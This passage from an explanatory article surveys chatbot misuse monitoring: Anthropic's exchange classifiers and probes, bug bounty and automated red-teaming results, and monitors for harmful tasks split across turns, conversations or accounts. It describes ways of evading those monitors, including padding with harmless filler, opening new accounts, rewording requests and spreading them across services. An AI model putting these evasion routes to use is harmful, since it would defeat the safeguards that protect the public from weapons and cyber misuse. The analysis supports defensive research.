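Cunningham and colleagues describe this as 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, although the rates in the table differ by a factor of 2.1. Both ratios are imprecise because they rest on only 15 vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally weak and each discovery were independent, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 by chance about a quarter of the time. The 100 hours come from one participant's estimate for one attack.

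The systems differ in classifier size as well as context. In the older design, a small internal model read the replies. The exchange classifier was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, which made the whole system about 50% more expensive to run. Some of the improvement may come from using a better model. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have had to test a classifier of the same size that read only the replies.

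The two systems also protected different chatbots. The separate classifiers guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little, because the 2025 tests showed that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers. If anything, a more capable chatbot may be better at following complicated instructions to disguise its answers, which would have made harmful answers harder for the exchange classifier to detect.

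The new design did better while refusing fewer queries on Anthropic's production traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073% for the separate classifiers. This is good evidence that it could distinguish harmful from harmless conversations more accurately, whether because of the context, the larger model or both.

### A probe for all traffic, a classifier for the suspicious part

To reduce compute, Anthropic first tried a pair of exchange classifiers. The first checked all traffic and sent the roughly 10% it flagged to the second, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 about three times its size. If the second uses 1 unit of compute per conversation it checks, the pair uses an average of about 0.33 units per conversation for the first check and 0.10 for the second, so the first check accounts for roughly 77% of the total.

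This system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a factor of 3 to the updated second classifier and other engineering improvements, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the two-stage design. Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the same rate as before.

Since the first check used most of the computation, the final system replaced it with a linear probe that uses activations the chatbot has already computed. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score *z*. A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, 3 to about 95% and −3 to about 5%. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, this takes around 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

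Single tokens can produce stray high scores, so the researchers trained the probe on the average of the latest 16:

s = (sum of the latest 16 values of z) / 16

If *p* is the probability that corresponds to *s*, and *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, the loss is:

loss = Σₜ wₜ · [ −y · log pₜ − (1 − y) · log(1 − pₜ) ]

wₜ = exp(sₜ / τ) / (sum of exp(s / τ) over all positions)

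Cunningham and colleagues set the temperature τ to 1. Each exchange has only one label, as in the 2025 training, but the weights make that label count more for some tokens than for others.

As with SingProbe, the weighting lets the probe score a harmless opening as harmless even when harm often follows, so the probe does less forecasting and more detection of harm that has already appeared. The researchers compared several losses on recorded attacks, and the version with both smoothing and weighting let the fewest attacks through.

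Smoothing has much the same benefits and drawbacks here as in AERIC. If *z* jumps from −3 to 3 when harm begins, the 16-token average takes eight tokens to reach 0, however long the safe opening was. The researchers found that much shorter or longer windows worked less well. In use, they replace the window with a running average, which needs only one stored number.

When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to another classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

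final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, which is below the threshold of 0, so the reply continues. If the classifier instead gives 1, the result is 1.55 and the service stops the reply.

Combining the scores helps because the two monitors tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ran both on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teamers whose attempts were not in the training data. The rankings of these exchanges by the probe and the external classifier agreed less than the rankings by two external classifiers. The combination let through fewer attacks than either monitor alone. The researchers chose the best weights on the same data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

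The probe alone let through about 1.4% of these attacks, nearly matching the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. As in FreoStream, the second check can cancel such false alarms, but it never receives the attacks that the first check misses.

These recorded attacks provide little evidence of how much of a reply a user can read before the service stops it, because the researchers counted an attack as blocked if the monitor flagged it at any point, even in the last sentence. They acknowledge that this may underestimate the attack success rate.

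### The production system's results

The table compares all four systems, with costs relative to the two separate classifiers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
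| Probe, then combined scores | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system needs far less computation, about a fortieth of what the single exchange classifier uses. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The 2025 classifiers added 23.7%.

The refusal rate comes from a December 2025 trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which the system scored conversations without blocking them and flagged about one query in 2,000. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the earlier system's 0.38%, but that older figure was not statistically significant. The drop is 32% compared with the reimplemented version of the old design, and both of the other exchange-based designs refused less.

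Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The final system has the lowest discovery rate of the four systems, but one vulnerability is too few to rank it against the other exchange-based systems. If it were exactly as weak as the system that runs two exchange classifiers in sequence, it would have at most one of the two systems' six combined vulnerabilities about half the time.

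Pooling the results gives firmer evidence for reading request and reply together. The three systems that did so had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and the rate for the separate classifiers was 2.3 times as high. If all the systems were equally weak and each discovery were independent, a result this favourable would occur about 4% of the time. In practice discoveries are not independent, because one person can find several related attacks.

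For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants the old questions with their grading lists for practice. The practice material and the larger reward should have made attacks more likely to succeed, which counts in the new systems' favour, but the new questions may have been easier or harder than the old ones.

Anthropic says nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning that no attack passed on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues themselves define a universal jailbreak less strictly, as a strategy that works on a majority of the target questions. The one high-risk vulnerability passed on at least six, so it was universal by that definition, at half the detail of an unguarded answer. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts working outside the bounty found universal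 jailbreaks for the two exchange classifiers in sequence, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The campaigns' results support reading the request and reply together as a defence against disguised and scattered content. But none of the campaigns sorted attacks by when the harm appeared, so the results can't show whether a monitor that forecasts harm would have stopped more attacks than one that detects it.

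### Newer models and automated attackers

Anthropic has kept using real-time classifiers on its newer models, but how much they block varies by model. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have filters that block help with known chemical and biological weapons, while the more capable Opus 5.5 has broader filters that also restrict biology research with both beneficial and harmful uses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.2, released in November, as strong. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions.

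The broader filters are far more intrusive than one would expect from the 0.05% refusal rate in the December trial. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the first version of Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a weaker model. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless content and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85%. Blocking this broadly makes evasion harder, because a disguised request has to look unrelated to biology, but it also gives students and patients worse answers.

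In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get the same model, Fable 5, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts routine coding more often. Anthropic adds that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

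Other results from 2026 also concern cybersecurity. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bug bounty on Fable 5 produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks and no universal one, after about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. In its September system card, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1. These results are encouraging, but they don't extend the comparison between the four systems because they involve different harms and severity standards from the weapons questions.

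A classifier also protects only the conversations it checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering, based on a risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. An attacker with access to an unfiltered channel would not need to split up or disguise anything.

The most important recent evidence on robustness comes from an October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with people in bug bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers. The test covered eight questions and three generations of classifiers, or 24 combinations. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

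This comparison ranks attacks against each other, so it doesn't measure how often either side obtained a dangerous answer. It does weaken the case for measuring security in human hours. A vulnerability that took a skilled person 30 or 100 hours to find in the earlier bounties might take an automated system much less time, and an adversary could run many copies of it at once. Anthropic can use the same tool to find weaknesses first and retrain its classifiers, but it says it cannot guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

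## Harm divided among several turns or requests

An exchange classifier can catch a request scattered through one message, but a user can also collect the fragments over several replies and combine them without the model's help. A streaming monitor's options for dealing with this depend on where the fragments are.

| Case | Film-site version | What a monitor of the current prefix can see |
|---|---|---|
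| Fragments in one conversation | The user asks about the suspects one at a time | One fragment, plus the earlier ones if the service passes on the conversation |
| Fragments in separate conversations | The user asks about each suspect in a new chat or from a new account | One fragment |
| Request changes during generation | The user asks about the scenery, then redirects the chatbot to the ending halfway through | All the text so far, but the new request only if the service passes it on |

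### Six harmless questions

Suppose a film has seven suspects and the site's chatbot will say whether a minor character is innocent. A user asks about six of them in turn, and each reply clears one, so the seventh must be the murderer. Here are invented scores from three ways of monitoring this conversation, each with a threshold of 0.5.

| After message | Message alone | Running total | Whole conversation, reread |
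|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A monitor that scores each message alone can miss harm that is spread across a conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) formally defines this failure as a case where the conversation as a whole is unsafe, every turn scores below the single-turn threshold, and some score that takes the history into account would cross its own threshold.

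Forecasting doesn't help a monitor that checks one reply at a time, because each of the six replies ends harmlessly and a low forecast of harm is correct. To benefit from forecasting, the monitor would have to read the earlier turns and be trained on labels for whole conversations. It might then detect after three or four questions that the user is working through a list.

The running total reaches the threshold at the fifth message, but it would do the same for a fan who asked six unrelated questions that each scored 0.1, because the scores are added whether or not the messages are related. Treating the scores as independent probabilities doesn't solve this, since the chance that at least one of the six messages is harmful would be 1 − 0.9^6, or 0.47, for both users. Only the monitor that rereads the conversation can distinguish between the two users.

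A service could subtract a little from the running total at each turn so that old suspicion fades. If it subtracts 0.05, a fragment that scores 0.1 raises the total by only 0.05, and a harmless message that scores 0 lowers it by 0.05. An attacker who sent one harmless message after each fragment would then keep the total close to zero.

Rereading earlier turns takes more computation. If all turns are the same length, a monitor that starts again from the beginning at every turn reads 21 turns' worth of text over six turns, and 1,275 over 50. Storing the calculations for earlier text avoids much of this work, as it does for Anthropic's exchange classifier.

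### False alarms over a long conversation

Watching for longer also gives a monitor more chances to be wrong. If it has a 0.1% false positive rate per turn and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless 50-turn conversation is:

1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9%

To lower the false positive rate to 0.1% per conversation, the service would need a rate of about 0.002% per turn. That would require a higher threshold, which would miss more harm.

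The problem is worse for a monitor that follows an account for months. Someone who sends 20 messages a day sends 7,300 in a year, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per turn they would almost certainly trigger at least one false alarm. A rule that suspends an account after any alarm would eventually suspend nearly every regular user. In practice, false alarms are spread less evenly across users. A toxicologist might trigger the monitor every week while a film fan never does, so fewer people would have false alarms, but some of them would have many.

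### Tests on whole conversations

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures how much the earlier turns help. The benchmark contains about 6,200 records of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search. For the part on divided tasks, the researchers took 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones that others had split into steps, typically seven for a harmful task. The language model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and simulated the tools. The researchers also made a second version of each harmful conversation, with unrelated harmless requests between some of the steps.

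The monitors were language models that gave each message they checked a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The table shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor and thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, read alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
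| The intent of the whole conversation so far | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's current action, read in context | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |

Judging the whole conversation gave a higher AUC than judging the current message alone on all nine models that ran both tests. A model with only 2 billion parameters still reached an AUC of 0.941, so a service could use a small monitor to reduce the computation needed to reread the conversation. The inserted requests made little difference, changing AUC by at most 0.012 with Gemma 4.

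But a monitor that read single messages already caught more than three-quarters of the harmful conversations. Many of the fragments must therefore have looked suspicious by themselves, unlike the six questions about suspects. Real adversaries could divide a task more carefully, and Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how well the monitors would work against adversaries who did.

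In the last column, a first flag is timely if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that carries out the overall goal. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. In a sample of 21 early flags, 18 were on preparation for the harm, such as drafting a deceptive email, and one was a plain mistake. The monitor that judged intent also tended to flag the user's request just before the agent acted on it. When the researchers moved those flags to the agent's next message, the monitor's share of timely flags rose from 16.6% to 41.0%. Much of this monitor's poor timing score therefore comes from how the benchmark scores early warnings, as with token-level AUC on SingStreamBench.

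A monitor that flags early may stop a conversation in which the agent was about to refuse. This prevents no harm, although a service might still want to know about the user's attempt. In 548 altered conversations, the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful. The intent monitor flagged 95.1% of these conversations and the action monitor flagged 46.9%.

The 10% limit on false alarms is also far too high for ordinary traffic, where Anthropic's final classifier system flagged about 0.05% of queries. When Pramod and colleagues tried a 2% limit, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold, because too many harmless conversations received the highest scores.

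A monitor can keep a short numerical summary of the conversation and update it at each turn, which avoids rereading earlier turns. Mishra and colleagues built such a monitor with about 52,000 parameters. It tracks changes in topic, the sensitive details disclosed so far and how often the model refuses. They trained it on synthetic conversations and tested it on 972 conversations from other collections, where its AUC was 0.919. The smallest Qwen3Guard-Gen model, which read the full transcripts, reached 0.997. The harmful and harmless test conversations came from different sources, so differences in style may have helped both monitors tell them apart.

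The researchers matched the number of turns in that test because, in the original version of one collection, every harmful conversation had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn, so a monitor could get a perfect score by counting turns.

### When the request changes during generation

Some products let the user redirect the output while the model is still producing it. A filter that checked only the opening request and a forecast made before the redirection both miss the change. A streaming monitor can still catch the resulting output, but it has to react to a change that it could not have predicted from the opening.

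Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, tested this with a model that makes five-second, 81-frame videos and releases them in seven chunks. In their monitor, a small classifier called the guard reads the generator's internal signals for every chunk. If its score crosses a threshold, a larger model checks the chunk and decides whether to stop the video before the viewer sees that chunk. The researchers measured exposure, the number of harmful frames released.

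When the requests named the harm, the two-stage monitor cut average exposure from 46.25 frames to 2.35. Running the larger model on every chunk cut it to 0.91 but meant checking about 15 times as many frames of harmless video. A request filter did better still, since it blocked 366 of the 374 unsafe requests and the other eight produced no harm.

The filter did much worse on 509 requests that never named any harm, blocking only 21.8% of them. Of these, 130 were plainly benign requests on risky subjects, such as footage of amateur boxing, although Cao and colleagues describe all 509 as written with an unsafe intention. The filter blocked 20.8% of the 130, so it barely distinguished them from the rest. Harm appeared in 21.2% of the videos from all 509 requests and in 23.8% of those from the 130, which shows that a generator can produce harmful video from a benign request.

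The researchers then changed the request partway through 360 videos, to an unsafe request in 240 and to another benign one in 120. Automatic detectors confirmed harm after 33.8% of the unsafe changes and 5.0% of the benign ones. The guard's score rose by an average of 2.44 after an unsafe change and 0.14 after a benign one, so it was responding to the harm, not just to the change. But the score often didn't rise enough to trigger the larger model.

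| Defence after a mid-stream change | Average harmful frames released |
|---|---|
| None | 10.93 |
| Larger model on randomly chosen chunks, at the same cost | 9.66 |
| Guard, then larger model | 6.63 |
| Image classifier, two frames per second | 4.02 |
| Larger model on every chunk | 1.48 |

The guard cut exposure by 39%, compared with 95% when the request named the harm from the start. Cao and colleagues explain that the generator's stored state still reflects the benign opening, so the picture changes before the internal signals do. An earlier result fits this explanation. When the original request announced a harmful turn later in the video, the generator had the harmful request from the beginning, and late harm led to more exposure than immediate harm in two of four categories and less in the other two.

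This is some of the most direct evidence on harm that follows an innocuous opening, and it favours checking the output over relying on internal signals to detect a change. A language model's activations may adapt faster than a video generator's, so the delay may be different for text. The larger model also helped to label the harm, which biases the results in favour of the defence that ran it on every chunk. In a blinded audit, 50 people judged 790 chunks and found that 96.1% of the labels marking harm were correct.

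The study also compared a running total of the guard's scores with a rule that used only the latest score. With the larger model making the final decision, exposure was 2.43 frames with the total and 2.35 with the latest score alone. A total helps when evidence builds up slowly, but most of these videos turned harmful and stayed that way.

### Why permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one

If the user asks about each suspect in a new conversation, no prefix contains more than one fragment. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, show why a filter that judges each answer separately can't guarantee safety in this situation. Let *P* be the set of answers that the filter permits. The user wants a forbidden answer *w* and knows a structure *S* that builds it from permitted parts:

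w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), where w is not in P but every e is

The user asks for each part in a separate conversation and combines the parts afterwards. In the film example, *S* is the rule that the only suspect not yet cleared must be the murderer. A more accurate filter doesn't help, because it would correctly allow every part. The filter could remove one of the parts from *P*, but then nobody with an innocent use for that part could get it either. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of malicious software assembled from functions that are each ordinary code.

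The argument assumes that the filter has no memory of earlier conversations and that the user knows how to combine the parts. Combining them may be the hardest step in a technical project, although the model may teach the user that too. The argument shows that a filter without memory can always fail in principle, but not how often people will manage to exploit this.

Glukhov and four co-authors returned to the problem in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), arguing that developers should measure how much a model's answers help an adversary infer something dangerous, instead of asking whether each answer is dangerous. If the seven suspects are equally likely at first, the first answer raises the user's chance of naming the murderer from 14% to 17%. The sixth raises it from 50% to 100%, although both answers clear one suspect in the same words. Refusing to clear more than three suspects would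 cap the chance at 25%, but a fan with an innocent fourth question would get no answer. The researchers accept that any proper defence will make models less useful to harmless users.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether dividing a task helps an attacker in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that were too hard for weak models and that safety-trained models usually refused. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly. A weak model that split each question into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's answers got 45.3% right.

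### Following accounts and linking them

The theoretical limit applies to filters without memory, so one possible solution is to give the monitor memory. Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first tried a monitor that read a window of each user's most recent queries. It worked when about half of the queries in the window were fragments of a harmful task, but failed when the user sent enough harmless queries to push the fragments out. They then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious queries, however old, and had a language model judge them together. In tests on simulated users with 10 to 400 past queries, Llama 3 70B had an AUC of 0.71 when judging single queries and 0.86 when judging users. For a version of Llama Guard trained on similar attacks, AUC rose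 only from 0.76 to 0.79.

This method needs little storage and one extra model call per query. But harmless filler weakened it, so a service would have to flag more innocent users to catch the same share of harmful ones. It also depends on tracing queries to a stable account, so an adversary can evade it by opening new accounts.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, addressed that weakness by looking for related requests across accounts. They cite an attack in which someone used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic pieced it together later from separate sessions. The new monitor tries to do this while the attack is still going on:

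1. A standard monitor scores each request for suspicion.
2. The system turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and adds it to the most similar group of earlier requests.
3. If the request scores high enough or its group has accumulated enough suspicious ones, a language model reads the most suspicious requests in the group together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

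The researchers hid 50 cybersecurity tasks, each divided among several requests, in harmless traffic from coding and web agents. Both monitors used the language model GPT-4.1 mini. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of the attack's harmful requests.

| Harmless traffic, relative to attack traffic | Monitor with grouping: attacks caught | Standard monitor: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
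| 10 times | 81.1–87.2%, with 2.35–3.09% of harmless conversations refused | 75.0%, with 2.72% refused |
| 100 times | 65.8%, with 1.47% refused | 55%, with 1.47% refused |

Grouping helped in both settings, and it added almost no delay for about 99% of requests because the final step rarely ran. False alarms would still be a serious problem. At a rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse something in 14,700 of them. Attacks are also likely to be much rarer in real traffic than one conversation in a hundred. The measure of success is generous, since an adversary may have most of what they need before the first refusal.

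Memory of earlier requests does make the attack harder. Suppose a task takes 40 fragments and the service detects the pattern at the sixth fragment from one account. The adversary then needs at least eight accounts and has to stop the service from linking them. Opening each account takes more than a few minutes if the service requires a payment card or proof of identity.

Keeping a record of past requests also makes repeated attempts risky. If a monitor keeps no record, an adversary can fail many times without raising suspicion. Six red-teamers spent two months attacking the monitor that groups requests, with full access to its scores. They tended to reuse variations of the same attack, so the monitor flagged more of their requests as related ones built up, even when they switched accounts. This helped it catch ordinary jailbreaks as well as divided tasks. But the red-teamers also found that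 describing the same task in different words could keep related requests from being grouped, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues concede that a determined adversary can still hide. An adversary can also divide the questions among different companies' models, so that no single company can see the pattern.

The privacy objection to this protection is that it requires watching everyone. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and point out that false alarms can send harmless conversations to human reviewers. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, often assuming that each conversation is separate. A monitor that tracks accounts links those conversations, and one that groups requests also compares them with other people's.

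A service can intrude less on users' privacy by storing less of their history. Thirty suspicious queries reveal less about a person than a full history, and a numerical summary reveals even less. But suspicious queries are the part of a history most likely to be embarrassing or misleading out of context. The service could also delete its records after 30 days, though a patient adversary could then spread the questions over several months.
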